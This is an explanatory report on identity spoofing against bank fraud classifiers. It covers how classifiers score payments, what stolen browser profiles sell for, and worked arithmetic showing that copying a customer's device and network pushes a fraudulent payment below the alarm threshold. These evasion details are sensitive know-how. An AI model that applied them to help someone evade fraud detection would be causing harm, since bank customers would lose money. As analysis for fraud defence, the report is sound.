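# Identity spoofing against transaction fraud classifiers: how it is tested and why accuracy metrics miss it

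## What does a fraud classifier see, and what counts as identity spoofing?

Banks and card companies handle millions of payments and rely partly on fraud classifiers to detect the fraudulent ones. A fraud classifier is a statistical model, trained on past transactions, that scores how likely each new transaction is to be fraudulent. When the score passes a set level, called the alarm threshold, the firm blocks the transaction or sends it to an analyst.

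Much of that score depends on identity attributes, the inputs that indicate who is transacting: the device, network address, email, billing address and account age. They identify a person only indirectly, through equipment and records that a thief can sometimes obtain. Identity spoofing means presenting a legitimate customer's identity attributes so that the classifier scores a fraudulent transaction as that customer's own. The payload, the parts of the transaction that carry out the theft (chiefly the recipient and the amount), can stay unchanged.

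### One payment, from click to label

Suppose a customer at home one evening sends €120 to a plumber she has paid once before. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) uses real data from a large banking group, recorded between 2012 and 2015. It lists what the bank's systems receive for a transfer like this: a user ID, the amount, a timestamp, a session identifier, the connection's IP address with its network and country, and the recipient's account number (IBAN) with its country code.

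This record alone doesn't show whether €120 is a lot for her or whether she usually pays from that address, so the bank combines the new payment with her earlier ones. It computes aggregated features, which are inputs derived from a customer's past transactions. Carminati and colleagues build most of theirs from one template. They apply a function, such as a count, sum or mean, either to all her past payments or only to those that share something with the new one, such as the IP address, recipient or session. They either limit the payments to a window of between one hour and thirty days or set no time limit. For example, the feature ip_count30d is the number of payments she made from this IP address in the last thirty days.

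Suppose she made eleven payments in that time (the median among the bank's customers with more than five a month), nine of them from home. The classifier then receives her €120 payment roughly as these values: eleven payments in thirty days, nine from this address, address not new, recipient not new, amount €15 above her mean. The researchers encode the time of day as a sine and a cosine, which places it on a circle, because as plain hours 23:00 and midnight would be twenty-three units apart instead of one.

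A customer or thief can submit only the raw record. The bank computes the aggregates internally, from a history that already exists. Some inputs can't be seen from outside the bank. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the average number of recent frauds at a payment terminal, which customers and fraudsters generally don't know.

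Firms differ in when they score a transaction. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a card system with five layers of control, modelled on their industrial partner's. The terminal checks the PIN, the card's status, the balance and the spending limit; for an online purchase, it queries a server at the card issuer. Blocking rules then refuse requests that look plainly fraudulent, without consulting any history. The system authorises whatever passes, and only then computes the aggregated features and feeds them to hand-written scoring rules and to the classifier. The riskiest transactions go to investigators, who phone the cardholder. The classifier therefore can't stop the payment it is scoring, and much of its value comes from getting the card blocked before the next one. According to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection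 system*, recent systems can skip the investigators when a score is very high and ask the cardholder directly, for instance by text message.

The alarm threshold depends heavily on staffing. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues model the day's alerts as the *k* riskiest transactions, where *k* is the number that investigators can check. Carminati and colleagues assume that a bank can inspect about 1% of a month's transactions, and they flag the top 1% by score. A fraudulent payment can therefore look suspicious and still escape review if enough other payments score higher.

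The last step is the label, which records whether the payment was a fraud and arrives late. Investigators label the few transactions they check, along with other recent ones from the same card. Cardholders dispute others, some quickly and some only when they read a statement, and the paperwork adds further delay. Everything else counts as genuine by default after enough days; Dal Pozzolo and colleagues give a month as an example. The firm then retrains the classifier on these labels, which happens daily in their system. A fraud that scores below the threshold and that the customer doesn't report therefore enters the training data labeled as genuine.

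Labels can also be wrong in the other direction. The Federal Reserve's *Better Fraud Data. Better Defense*, a set of model cases for classifying payment fraud in the United States, includes a case in which a woman orders goods from a library computer, receives them, and then tells her bank that someone else placed the order. If the bank believes her, it records as fraud a purchase that the real customer made from an unfamiliar computer.

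### Identity, behaviour and payload

Carminati and colleagues' feature list makes it fairly easy to sort the inputs by what a thief would have to change, although they do not sort them this way.

| Kind | Raw fields | Examples of what the classifier receives |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | IP address, network and its country, session | Whether the IP address is new for this customer; payments from this address in 30 days; whether the connection is national |
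| Behaviour | Timestamp, together with past payments | Time of day; number of payments in the last day; mean and spread of amounts over 30 days |
| Payload | Amount, recipient's account and its country | Amount; whether the recipient is new; payments to this recipient in 30 days |
| Mixed | Fields from more than one row | Distance of the amount from the customer's mean at this IP address; whether connection and recipient are in different countries |

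The transaction amount is in the mixed row because it belongs to two kinds at once. It is payload as a sum of money, and it describes behaviour when compared with the customer's mean. A thief who wants the amount to look normal for that customer has to steal less.

Identity attributes also account for a larger share of the classifier's inputs than of the fields in the raw record. One of the three feature sets in the 2020 study has 27 inputs, and nine of them depend on the IP address: counts and sums over three windows, a mean, a distance from that mean, and a yes-or-no flag for a new address. An attacker who connects from the customer's address changes all nine at once, to values computed from the customer's real history.

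The inputs in that study don't describe the device, but more recent systems use inputs that do. In *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026), a device fingerprint consists of the device model, operating system, browser and screen resolution, plus two anonymised identity fields. The system keeps a running count of the transactions from each fingerprinted device that turned out to be fraudulent, which helps it catch rings that run many stolen cards through one device. It counts only labels already known when a new transaction arrives, to account for the delay described above.

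*PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on the Brazilian instant-payment system Pix, illustrates what a current classifier takes as input. Its classifier receives the amount, the hour, the channel, whether the device and the counterparty are new, and ninety days of the payer's history. It also receives directory data, up to twelve hours out of date, on the receiving account's type and age, how many payments it has settled, any fraud markers and any open reports. The age of the payer's account is an identity attribute, but the age of the receiver's account describes the payload. This matters because a thief who copies everything about the payer still has to send the money to some account. In the simulation, about 40% of victims' transfers went to a receiver who already carried a fraud marker, although no public figure exists to check that share against.

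### A rare class and the standard metrics

A fraud classifier separates transactions into two classes, and one of them, fraud, is very rare. The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB) collect counts from payment firms across the European Economic Area. Their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) lists 17.06 million fraudulent card payments out of 111.05 billion in 2024, or 0.015%, about one in 6,500. The rate was 0.068% for remote card payments and 0.002% for credit transfers.

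These figures are low for at least two reasons. Most people pay honestly, and the counts cover payments that went through, so they probably omit fraud that earlier controls stopped. A classifier placed before those controls would process somewhat more fraud. Research datasets tend to contain a higher share of fraud. Frauds made up about 0.2% of the online card transactions that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied. Carminati and colleagues received data that the bank had already cleared of fraud, and added staged frauds until these made up about 1%.

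The usual metrics are all calculated from the confusion matrix, which counts four outcomes. The invented example below covers 100,000 transactions, 200 of them fraudulent, at a bank whose analysts can check 1,000 alerts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 160 true positives (TP) | 40 false negatives (FN) |
| Genuine | 840 false positives (FP) | 98,960 true negatives (TN) |

Five metrics follow directly.

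| Metric | Meaning | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all transactions that the classifier sorts correctly | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 99.1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged transactions that are frauds | TP / (TP + FP) | 16% |
| Recall, or true positive rate | Share of frauds that the classifier flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of genuine transactions that the classifier flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.84% |
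| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.27 |

With so few frauds the figures pull far apart, and a classifier that flagged nothing at all would reach an accuracy of 99.8%.

The sixth metric needs the scores themselves. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, has a simple reading: it is the probability that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine transaction. Writing *s* for the score and counting ties as half,

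AUC = P(*s*(fraud) > *s*(genuine)) + ½ P(*s*(fraud) = *s*(genuine)).

To calculate AUC in the example, one would compare each of the 200 frauds with each of the 99,800 genuine transactions, nearly 20 million pairs, and take the share in which the fraud gets the higher score. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is what random guessing would give. AUC does not depend on the alarm threshold.

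The rarity of fraud causes problems during training, before the classifier is evaluated. The fraud rate in *PixSim* is 0.0056%. At that rate, the software's automatic stopping rule, which ends training when results on a held-back sample stop improving, halted training after ten iterations in six of ten runs. The model had not yet learned the features that mark a victim's payment, and its AUC on held-out data was between 0.60 and 0.78, so the developers switched the rule off.

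### The definition and its edges

The short definition of identity spoofing at the start leaves some room for argument, so this section uses a stricter one. A payment is identity-spoofed fraud when someone with no authority over the account sets the payment's recipient or amount, and the payment reaches the classifier with the legitimate customer's identity attributes instead of the fraudster's.

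Let a payment consist of identity attributes *i*, behaviour *b* and payload *p*, let *s* be the classifier's score, and let τ be the alarm threshold. Spoofing replaces *i* with the customer's values *i\** and leaves *p* unchanged. It succeeds against a given classifier if *s*(*i*, *b*, *p*) > τ and *s*(*i\**, *b*, *p*) ≤ τ. A payment still counts as spoofed if the classifier flags it anyway, or if it would have passed without spoofing.

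Mimicry is the attack most similar to identity spoofing. Lunghi and colleagues trace the idea to intrusion detection, where attackers shaped their activity to resemble normal data. *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) brought it to banking and applied the term to frauds that mimic legitimate transactions. In this report, a mimicry attack also imitates the customer's usual amounts, hours and frequency. It changes *b* and often shrinks *p*. The evasion attack that Carminati and colleagues staged in 2020 is mostly mimicry. Their attacker freely chooses only the amount and the time. The recipient is fixed, typically a money mule (someone whose account passes stolen money on), and the connection comes from an address in the right country, which need not be the victim's.

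Account takeover is a different kind of category because it describes how the thief got in, not what the payment looks like to the classifier. The Federal Reserve's *Classifying Account Takeover Fraud Using the FraudClassifier and ScamClassifier* describes a hypothetical case. Jason buys data from a breach at an online retailer, uses a script to try logins until one opens Mona's bank account, replaces her password, email and phone number with his own, and transfers $8,700. The bank flags the transfer as unusually large and texts the number on file, which is now Jason's, and he confirms it. The case doesn't involve copying Mona's device or network address. The failure occurs at the confirmation step, after the bank has flagged the transfer.

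A takeover gives the thief the identity attributes that come with the login, above all the age of the account, but not the victim's device or network address. In one of the frauds Carminati and colleagues staged, a thief steals the credentials and one-time password, then pays from his own device. For testing purposes, this is takeover without spoofing. If the thief also made his connection look like the victim's, it would be both.

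A fraudster using a synthetic identity has no victim's profile to copy. In the Federal Reserve's example, a man opens an account under a name assembled from stolen and invented details, moves a large deposit offshore and never returns. He is an authorised user of that account, even though he opened it under a false name. *AI-Based Identity Fraud Detection* (Zhang, Gill and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes identity theft, which is unlawfully acquiring someone's information, from identity fraud, which is using stolen or fabricated identities for gain. It also separates login checks, such as face recognition, from continuous authentication, which monitors behaviour and device characteristics throughout a session. Identity spoofing, as the term is used here, is a problem for something closer to continuous authentication, while forged documents and deepfaked faces mostly concern login checks.

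A poisoning attack alters the training data so that the model itself comes out wrong, whereas spoofing is an evasion attack, which changes only the input at the moment of scoring. Lunghi and colleagues consider poisoning very hard in this field, because even many fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to inject enough transactions to matter. They add that frequent retraining may make it easier by giving recent data more influence. Evasion can also slightly and unintentionally poison the training data, because a successful spoof that nobody disputes enters the training set with the label "genuine".

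Identity spoofing also excludes scams in which the real customer makes the payment, such as a $10,000 wire to someone met on a dating site, because every identity attribute is true. In the EBA and ECB figures, manipulation of the payer accounted for 71% of fraudulent credit transfers by number in 2024, up from 55% a year earlier, so at most 29% could have involved spoofing. By contrast, the fraudster issued the order himself in about 97% of fraudulent card payments. Some scams may still involve spoofing. In another of the Federal Reserve cases, a criminal uses a fake bank message to get a customer's password and one-time code, then makes the transfer himself. That could count as spoofing if he also copied the customer's device or address.

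**Malware on the victim's own device.** Banking Trojans can alter a transaction inside the victim's browser without the user or the software on the machine noticing, and some also infect the phone to collect one-time codes, as Carminati and colleagues described in 2018. The payment then comes from the right IP address, network and session. This counts as spoofing under the definition, even though nothing is counterfeit, because the Trojan's operator sets the recipient while the classifier receives the customer's attributes instead of the operator's. The definition depends on who set the recipient or amount, not on who started the payment, because a Trojan can redirect a transfer that the customer began herself. The classifier receives the same inputs as it would from a perfect copy of the customer's device, but malware needs a different defence because a check that exposes a forged fingerprint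 has nothing to find on a real device.

Suppose a teenage son uses the family laptop, with his mother's password saved in the browser, to send money to a friend. If she allowed the payment, there is no fraud. If she didn't, the case meets the first half of the definition of identity spoofing, and the classifier receives the same data as it would from a flawless spoof. It doesn't meet the second half, because the laptop and home connection are as much his as hers, so he hasn't substituted anything for her equipment. The case therefore falls narrowly outside identity spoofing, but it exposes the same weakness: a device attribute identifies a machine, which several people may use.

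Official categories do not settle such cases. In a similar example from the Federal Reserve, a roommate logs in with Steve's ID and password and redirects his recurring payment. The Federal Reserve classifies this as compromised credentials because the roommate had no authority and used stolen login details. The classification does not depend on whose computer the roommate used or whether the payment looked like Steve's, so a bank that counts fraud this way cannot tell from its totals how many cases involved spoofing.

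## Which customer attributes can a fraudster copy, and at what cost?

To copy a customer's identity attributes, a fraudster has to obtain each value and then get the bank's systems to receive it. The difficulty depends mostly on where the bank gets the value. The person making the payment types in the billing address, so a fraudster only needs to know it. The secret key in a payment card's chip is much harder to copy because it never leaves the chip. The table ranks the attributes from easiest to hardest to copy.

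| Source of the attribute | Examples | What the fraudster needs | Copyable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed in by the user | Email, billing address | The customer's details | Yes, exactly |
| Reported by the user's software | Operating system, screen size, fonts | Values from the customer's device, and software that repeats them | Yes, while the values are current |
| Observed by the network | IP address, country | A connection that leaves from the right place | Country or city easily, the customer's own address rarely |
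| Accumulated over time | Account age, payment history | Control of the account | No, but it comes with the account |
| Bound to a secret key in hardware | Chip card, security key | The genuine device, or a live link to it | No |

The order reflects how hard each attribute is to copy, not how much it costs to obtain. Nobody can copy ten years of account history, but a stolen login to an account with that history may cost only a few dollars.

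### What the user types and what the browser reports

Details the customer types in offer the least protection, because every shop she has used holds the same ones and malware can record them as she fills in a form. A thief who uses her email address may alert her, because receipts and warnings go to her unless he also controls the mailbox.

A fraudster can copy a customer's browser details, although there are many of them and most customers never see them. A website collects these details by running a short program in the visitor's browser, and together they form a browser fingerprint. *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking, describes how a service can compare the fingerprint at a new login with those from earlier sessions and ask for further proof, such as a one-time password, if they differ a lot. But the program runs on the visitor's machine, so whoever controls that machine controls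 what the program reports. Any other website the customer visits can also run the same program in her browser and collect her fingerprint.

Lin, Ilia and colleagues, in *Phish in Sheep's Clothing*, tested how useful a copied fingerprint is to an attacker. They examined 300 popular websites that supported a second login factor, such as a code sent to a phone. Only 16 used the fingerprint to recognise a returning device. The rest relied on cookies, small files that a site stores in the browser. But the 16 included two of the four banks and four of the eight tax-preparation services in the sample.

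The researchers recorded one laptop's fingerprint and presented it, with the correct password, from a second laptop running a different operating system and browser. Fourteen of the services normally required a second factor from an unfamiliar device, and nine of those let the second laptop in without one. The researchers retested the affected services at least 20 times between April and September 2021, and some services changed their checks during that period.

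Most of these results depended on the network address. Five of the fourteen services didn't check it, and all five accepted the copied browser. Of the nine that did, one accepted any address in the customer's city, three accepted an address reported by the visitor's own software, which the visitor can falsify, and five required an address the customer had used before. The attack failed against those last five. These were login checks, though, and a fraud classifier weighs the same kind of input against many others. Lin and colleagues didn't measure how far a copied fingerprint would move a fraud score.

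Some sites try to make copying harder by having the browser draw a hidden image, which comes out slightly differently on different machines. If every site used its own image, a fingerprint collected for one site would be useless at another. But three of the tax services ran the same open-source library with its default settings, so they used the same images. Across ten further banks, Lin and colleagues found only nine fixed images and two random ones.

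Phishing pages, which imitate a real site to collect passwords, already gather much of this data. Among the pages whose code Lin and colleagues could trace, the share that took some browser fingerprint rose from 74% in the year to June 2019 to 91% in the year to April 2021. Sanchez-Rola, Bilge and colleagues (2023) found in *Rods with Laser Beams* that the share of phishing pages using fingerprinting doubled between the first and last month of their study. Most phishing pages in Lin and colleagues' study took too few values to copy a fingerprint completely, but a growing number aimed at certain financial institutions took enough.

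### Addresses, histories and keys

An IP address is harder to falsify because the bank doesn't rely on the browser to report it. The bank's server sends its replies to the address a connection comes from. A fraudster who falsely claims another address never receives those replies, so he has to route his traffic through a machine that has that address.

A fraudster can cheaply get an IP address in the right country or city from an ordinary proxy or VPN service. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes growing criminal use of residential proxies, which pass traffic through internet-connected devices in people's homes. Criminals rent these connections or hijack them. One service that police took down in 2026 sold licences to use infected home routers, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol disrupts botnet funneling abuse material through home routers* (2026).

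Such a connection looks like it comes from a household, but usually not the victim's. In Carminati and colleagues' feature list, a proxy in the right country would pass the check for a national connection, but the nine IP-based inputs would still describe an address the victim had never used. To match those inputs, the fraudster needs a machine on her network, which probably means malware on one of her devices or her router.

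Account age and payment history are stored in the bank's own records, which an outsider can't edit. A fraudster can take over an account that already has a long history, or open one and wait. Opening accounts is easy, and Europol notes that fraudsters exploit the quick sign-up at online-only banks to get a steady stream of them, but every new account starts with an age of zero.

Cookies fall between history and hardware in how hard they are to copy. After a customer proves who she is, the site stores a random value in her browser and treats the browser as familiar when it sends that value back. A thief can't guess the value but can use malware to copy the cookie file. One web-infrastructure provider in Lin and colleagues' study initially refused stolen cookies unless the browser details and IP address also matched. It later dropped both checks, and the stolen cookies then worked from any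 machine.

A key stored in hardware closes this gap. The chip in a card or security key uses a stored secret to answer a new challenge each time, so a fraudster cannot reuse a recorded answer. Manufacturers design the chip so that nobody can extract the secret. The EBA and ECB credit the worldwide adoption of the EMV standard for chip cards with helping to limit counterfeit-card fraud.

Some criminals now use the genuine card at a distance instead of copying it. In a relay attack, equipment forwards the exchange between a victim's card and a distant payment terminal in real time. The cryptography works as designed, and the bank correctly concludes that the genuine card took part. Europol reports that relay attacks increased in the EU during 2025.

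Other second factors vary in strength. Lin and colleagues cite a study of more than 350,000 attempts to hijack Google accounts, in which device-based factors blocked over 94% of the attempts that began with phishing. A code sent by email offers no protection if the thief can open the mailbox, and the thief may have bought the mailbox password in the same bundle as the bank login.

### The trade in stolen profiles

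Campobasso and Allodi (2020), in *Impersonation-as-a-Service*, studied an invite-only Russian market that sells bundles of data collected by malware on victims' computers. The bundles contain saved logins, cookies, browser details and form entries, which sometimes include card numbers and answers to security questions. The operators also supply software that reproduces the victim's browser on the buyer's machine. Infected computers keep sending updates, so the buyer's data stays current.

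In March 2020 the market listed about 262,000 profiles from 213 countries and territories. Prices ranged from $0.70 to $96 and averaged $7.83, and half the profiles cost $5 or less. About a quarter of the profiles in a detailed sample included logins for banking or payment services.

A profile's price depends mostly on which accounts it gives access to. In the researchers' fullest statistical model, which explains 79% of the variation in price, a login for a banking or payment service added about $6 and a cryptocurrency login about $10. Each fingerprint taken directly from the victim's device added only about $1.

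Only 4.3% of profiles had a real fingerprint. For others, the market can generate a synthetic one from whatever the malware collected. The low premium for a real fingerprint might mean that synthetic ones work well enough, or that few buyers need either. The second explanation would fit the finding that only 16 of 300 websites used fingerprints to recognise a device.

The researchers bought no profiles, for ethical reasons, so they couldn't test how well the copies worked. They cite an earlier study in which attacks using profile data from phishing kits were 40 times as likely to succeed as attacks using leaked passwords. Part of that gap probably comes from the passwords rather than the browser details, because a freshly phished password is more likely to be current than one from an old leak.

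Campobasso and Allodi (2023), in *Know Your Cybercriminal*, followed sales on the same market for 161 days in the first half of 2021. The market removes a profile once someone buys it, so a listing that disappears permanently indicates a sale. Of 11,357 profiles in the final sample, 1,193 sold within about a day. The average asking price was $21.32, and profiles that sold averaged $25.96. Both averages are well above the 2020 figure, perhaps partly because the later study covered only new listings, while the earlier one included older ones.

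Profiles generally sold better when the victim lived in a wealthier country. North American profiles made up 12% of the supply but 35% of sales. The number and type of logins mattered little to whether a profile sold, even though they had largely determined asking prices a year earlier.

The researchers estimate total revenue at $540,000 to $715,000 over the period. At the average sale price of $25.96, that is about 130 to 170 profiles a day. They also report trade of up to about 700 profiles and $4,000 a day, but that implies a price under $6 a profile, which is hard to reconcile with the average. The volume estimates are therefore rough, and they may be low because the sales model covers only a profile's first day on the market, when 58% of the observed sales took place.

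Prices from 2020 and 2021 may not hold today, but criminals still sell stolen data. In its 2026 assessment, Europol reports that large general-purpose criminal markets are shrinking, while smaller platforms specialise in bank accounts, card data and ways around one-time passwords. Europol also describes malware that steals logins as a key enabler of cyber-attacks throughout 2025. Witts (2026) reported in *Europol, Microsoft, And Industry Partners Recover 27 Million Stolen Credentials* that a police operation in June 2026 recovered 27 million stolen credentials.

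### What fraud statistics can count

Market studies show that fraudsters can buy what they need for spoofing, but not how many frauds involve it. Official statistics generally don't show this either, because their categories, like the Federal Reserve's, don't cover whether the device or address matched the customer's.

UK losses from unauthorised fraud, in which someone other than the customer makes the payment, were £343.5 million in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the trade body UK Finance reported in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Losses fell by 2% and cases by 17%, to 1.64 million, so the average loss per case rose by about 18%, to roughly £209. Nearly all spoofed payments should fall within this total, but it is a very loose upper limit because it also covers stolen physical cards and takeovers in which the thief used their own phone.

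By contrast, a second British count rose over the same six months. Organisations filed more than 220,000 cases with the National Fraud Database, run by the fraud-prevention body Cifas, which was a record for a first half-year. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) attributes the surge to account takeover and identity fraud. The two counts can diverge because one takeover may lead to twenty payments or to none. A rise in takeovers may mean more spoofing, but a takeover can happen without it.

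Some official figures are broader still. Austria's central bank, OeNB (2026), combines transfers, cards, direct debits and electronic money in its figure for cashless payment fraud. It put losses at €50.8 million for the first half of 2026, up from €45.2 million a year earlier but down from €70 million in the second half of 2025.

The European fraud figures from the EBA and ECB record whether a payment passed strong customer authentication, an EU requirement for two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a registered phone. In 2024, fraud rates for card payments were about seventeen times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the requirement may not apply, than for domestic payments. This suggests that the extra proof helps, although payments abroad also differ from domestic ones in other ways. For credit transfers, authenticated payments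 had a higher fraud rate than unauthenticated ones, probably because banks apply the check to riskier transfers. The figures don't show whether the fraudster copied the customer's device or address in either case.

A bank could partly answer this question by comparing the device and address used in each confirmed fraud with the customer's own. It would still miss some of the best copies, because when a customer disputes a payment that seems to come from her own phone at her own address, the bank may decide that she made it and reject the claim, so the case is never counted as fraud.

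Even if the market that Campobasso and Allodi followed had sold 700 profiles every day for a year, it would have sold only about 256,000 worldwide. European payment firms alone reported about 17 million fraudulent card payments in 2024. Unless a typical profile led to ten or more payments, that market could account for only a small part of card fraud on this scale. Other markets, phishing pages and malware on victims' devices would add to the number of spoofed payments, but these statistics don't measure by how much.

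## Why does copying identity attributes lower the fraud score?

A fraud classifier learns from past transactions which attributes tended to accompany fraud. If most fraudsters in that data paid from their own laptops and connections, the classifier learns to raise the score for a new device and lower it for one the customer has used before. A familiar device is evidence of an honest payment only because most fraudsters failed to copy it or didn't try.

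### How well past attackers copied

The figures on this are old and come from logins rather than payments. Li, Ranieri and colleagues (2017), in *Data breaches, phishing, or malware?*, followed the trade in stolen passwords for a year, up to March 2017. Hijackers had "varying success" at imitating a victim's past logins and device, according to Help Net Security's report on the study, *Phishing is a greater threat to users than keyloggers and third-party breaches*. Phishing victims were 400 times as likely as a random Google user to have their account hijacked, while victims of data breaches were only 10 times as likely. Working passwords explain only part of that fortyfold gap, because thieves held the current Google password of 25% of phishing victims and 7% of breach victims, a difference of less than four times. Better imitation of victims' logins and devices may explain some of the rest,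 although people who fall for phishing may also be easier targets in other ways.

Using LinkedIn data from the first half of 2015, Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016) checked in *Who Are You?* whether each login came from a country in the member's own history. The country matched in 96.3% of legitimate logins, 1.0% of the attempts in one botnet attack, and 93.3% of logins to accounts that LinkedIn's security team had found to be compromised. A familiar country was therefore excellent evidence that a login was genuine rather than from the botnet, since it was about 96 times as common among legitimate logins. It was almost no use for detecting the intruders who got into accounts, because their logins matched nearly as often as legitimate ones.

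Some of that contrast comes from selection. LinkedIn's defences already checked the country, so an intruder from the wrong country was less likely to get in and be counted. But the same selection occurs at a bank, because the frauds that get past its controls disproportionately have familiar attributes.

Freeman and colleagues score a login by comparing how common its network address and browser are among attacks with how common they are in the member's history. Their formula assumes that an attacker's address and browser are unrelated to whose account he is attacking, which they consider reasonable for indiscriminate attacks. Identity spoofing breaks that assumption because the fraudster picks his attributes to fit the victim.

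### The arithmetic of a score

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 0.5% of a bank's payments are fraudulent, and its classifier has learned how often three identity signs occur in fraudulent payments and in legitimate ones.

| Sign | Chance in fraud | Chance in legitimate payments | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New device | 0.80 | 0.04 | 20 | 0.20 / 0.96 = 0.21 |
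| Unfamiliar network | 0.64 | 0.08 | 8 | 0.36 / 0.92 = 0.39 |
| Billing address mismatch | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.50 / 0.90 = 0.56 |

A likelihood ratio is the chance of an observation in fraudulent payments divided by its chance in legitimate ones. Two signs from the payload, a high amount and a new recipient, have ratios of 6 and 4 respectively.

Before the classifier takes any sign into account, the odds of fraud are 0.5 to 99.5, or 1 to 199. Each sign then multiplies the odds by its ratio, provided that the signs are independent. That means that among frauds, and separately among legitimate payments, knowing one sign doesn't help to predict another. Statisticians call a classifier built on this assumption naive Bayes. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

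log-odds of fraud = log(1/199) + the sum of log(ratio) over all signs.

| Contribution to the log-odds | Thief's own attributes | Customer's attributes, copied |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | −5.29 | −5.29 |
| Device | +3.00 | −1.57 |
| Network | +2.08 | −0.94 |
| Billing address | +1.61 | −0.59 |
| High amount | +1.79 | +1.79 |
| New recipient | +1.39 | +1.39 |
| Total (from unrounded values) | +4.57 | −5.21 |
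| Odds of fraud | 96.5 to 1 | 0.0055 to 1 |
| Score | 99.0% | 0.54% |

The last step divides the odds by one plus the odds, so 96.5 / 97.5 gives 99.0%. The thief sends the same amount to the same account in both columns, but copying the identity attributes lowers his score to roughly the bank's average for all payments.

A classifier with no identity inputs would use the payload alone, which gives odds of fraud of 24 to 199, or a score of 10.8%. Copying therefore has two effects. It removes the suspicion that the thief's own equipment would have raised, and it makes the payment look familiar, which cuts the score by another factor of twenty. If every fraudster copied perfectly, familiar attributes would be as common in fraud as in legitimate payments, all three ratios would be 1, and 10.8% would be the correct score.

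Retraining could move the ratios in that direction, but only if spoofed frauds are labelled as fraud. If half of all labelled frauds came from familiar devices, the ratio for a familiar device would rise from 0.21 to 0.52. Spoofed frauds that go unreported are labelled genuine and lower the ratio. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also say in *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection* that insufficient training data causes a spurious correlation, which fraudsters exploit by falsifying features.

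The thief doesn't need to know any of these ratios. Freeman and colleagues point out that an attacker who can copy the two signals they use almost exactly gains nothing more by learning how the classifier combines them.

### How much copying is enough, and when it fails

Knowing the classifier helps a thief who can copy only some attributes. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues worked out this case for naive Bayes in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) and tested their approach on spam filters. They define the gap as the distance between a payment's log-odds and the alarm threshold. Each change the thief makes lowers the log-odds by an amount called its gain, and the payment avoids the alarm once the gains add up to the gap.

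The firm should flag a payment when the odds of fraud exceed a threshold, which is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a missed fraud. If a missed fraud costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is odds of 1 to 19, or a score of 5%. The thief in the example then faces a gap of 7.51 to the threshold. Copying the device reduces that gap by 4.56, copying the network by 3.02, and copying the billing address by 2.20.

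| What the thief copies | Score | Flagged at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.0% | Yes |
| Billing address | 91.5% | Yes |
| Network | 82.5% | Yes |
| Device | 50.1% | Yes |
| Network and billing address | 34.4% | Yes |
| Device and billing address | 10.0% | Yes |
| Device and network | 4.7% | No |
| All three | 0.54% | No |

The billing address is the easiest to get but helps the fraudster least. He can't pass without matching the network, which is usually the hardest of the three to copy. These rankings follow from the invented ratios, but Lin and colleagues found something similar at real login pages, where a copied browser failed against every service that required a network address the customer had used before.

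Dalvi and colleagues also give each change a cost. The attacker looks for the cheapest set of changes that closes the gap and makes them only if they cost less than success is worth. Suppose lowering the log-odds by one unit costs at least €20, whichever attribute is copied. Closing a gap of 7.51 then costs at least €150, more than a €100 theft is worth. A larger theft would justify the expense, but a larger amount also looks more suspicious, which widens the gap. Dalvi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the classifier and all the costs exactly. Real fraudsters don't, so they will sometimes pay for copies that don't work and sometimes copy more than they need.

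Even with all three attributes copied, a payment can still be caught if its payload is suspicious enough. At a threshold of 5%, the payload's combined ratio would have to exceed about 231, and a high amount to a new recipient reaches only 24. Suppose the receiving account also carries a fraud marker, and that such markers appear in 40% of frauds (roughly the share in the *PixSim* simulation) and in one of every 2,000 legitimate payments (an invented figure). The marker alone has a ratio of 800. Combined with the high amount and new recipient, it raises the spoofed payment's score to 81%, so the bank catches it.

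A recipient abroad can have a similar, weaker effect. In a 2018 study, Carminati and colleagues staged frauds that hijacked a customer's own session, with all payments coming from the victim's usual network address. The system caught a much larger share of the payments sent to foreign accounts than of those sent to domestic ones.

Legitimate customers also send large sums to new recipients, such as when they pay a builder or buy a car. A classifier that used only the payload would give these transactions the same 10.8% score as the spoofer's, which is above the threshold, and the bank would have to investigate all of them. To avoid this, the classifier lowers the score when the identity attributes are familiar, so a spoofer who copies those attributes also gets a lower score.

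### Dropping the independence assumption

In practice, fraud signals aren't independent. A thief using his own laptop is usually on his own connection too, and a customer abroad may have bought a new phone there. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that their two signals aren't independent either, since phone browsers tend to appear on phone companies' networks.

In the example, assuming independence means that a new device and an unfamiliar network occur together in 51% of frauds and 0.3% of legitimate payments. If the true figures are instead 60% and 2%, with the chance of each separate sign unchanged, the fraud-to-legitimate ratio for the pair falls from 160 to 30, because the second sign partly repeats the first. The unspoofed fraud then scores 94.8% and the fully spoofed one 1.2%. Copying cuts the odds of fraud by a factor of about 1,500, not 17,700, so naive Bayes exaggerated its effect,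 but the spoofed payment still passes easily.

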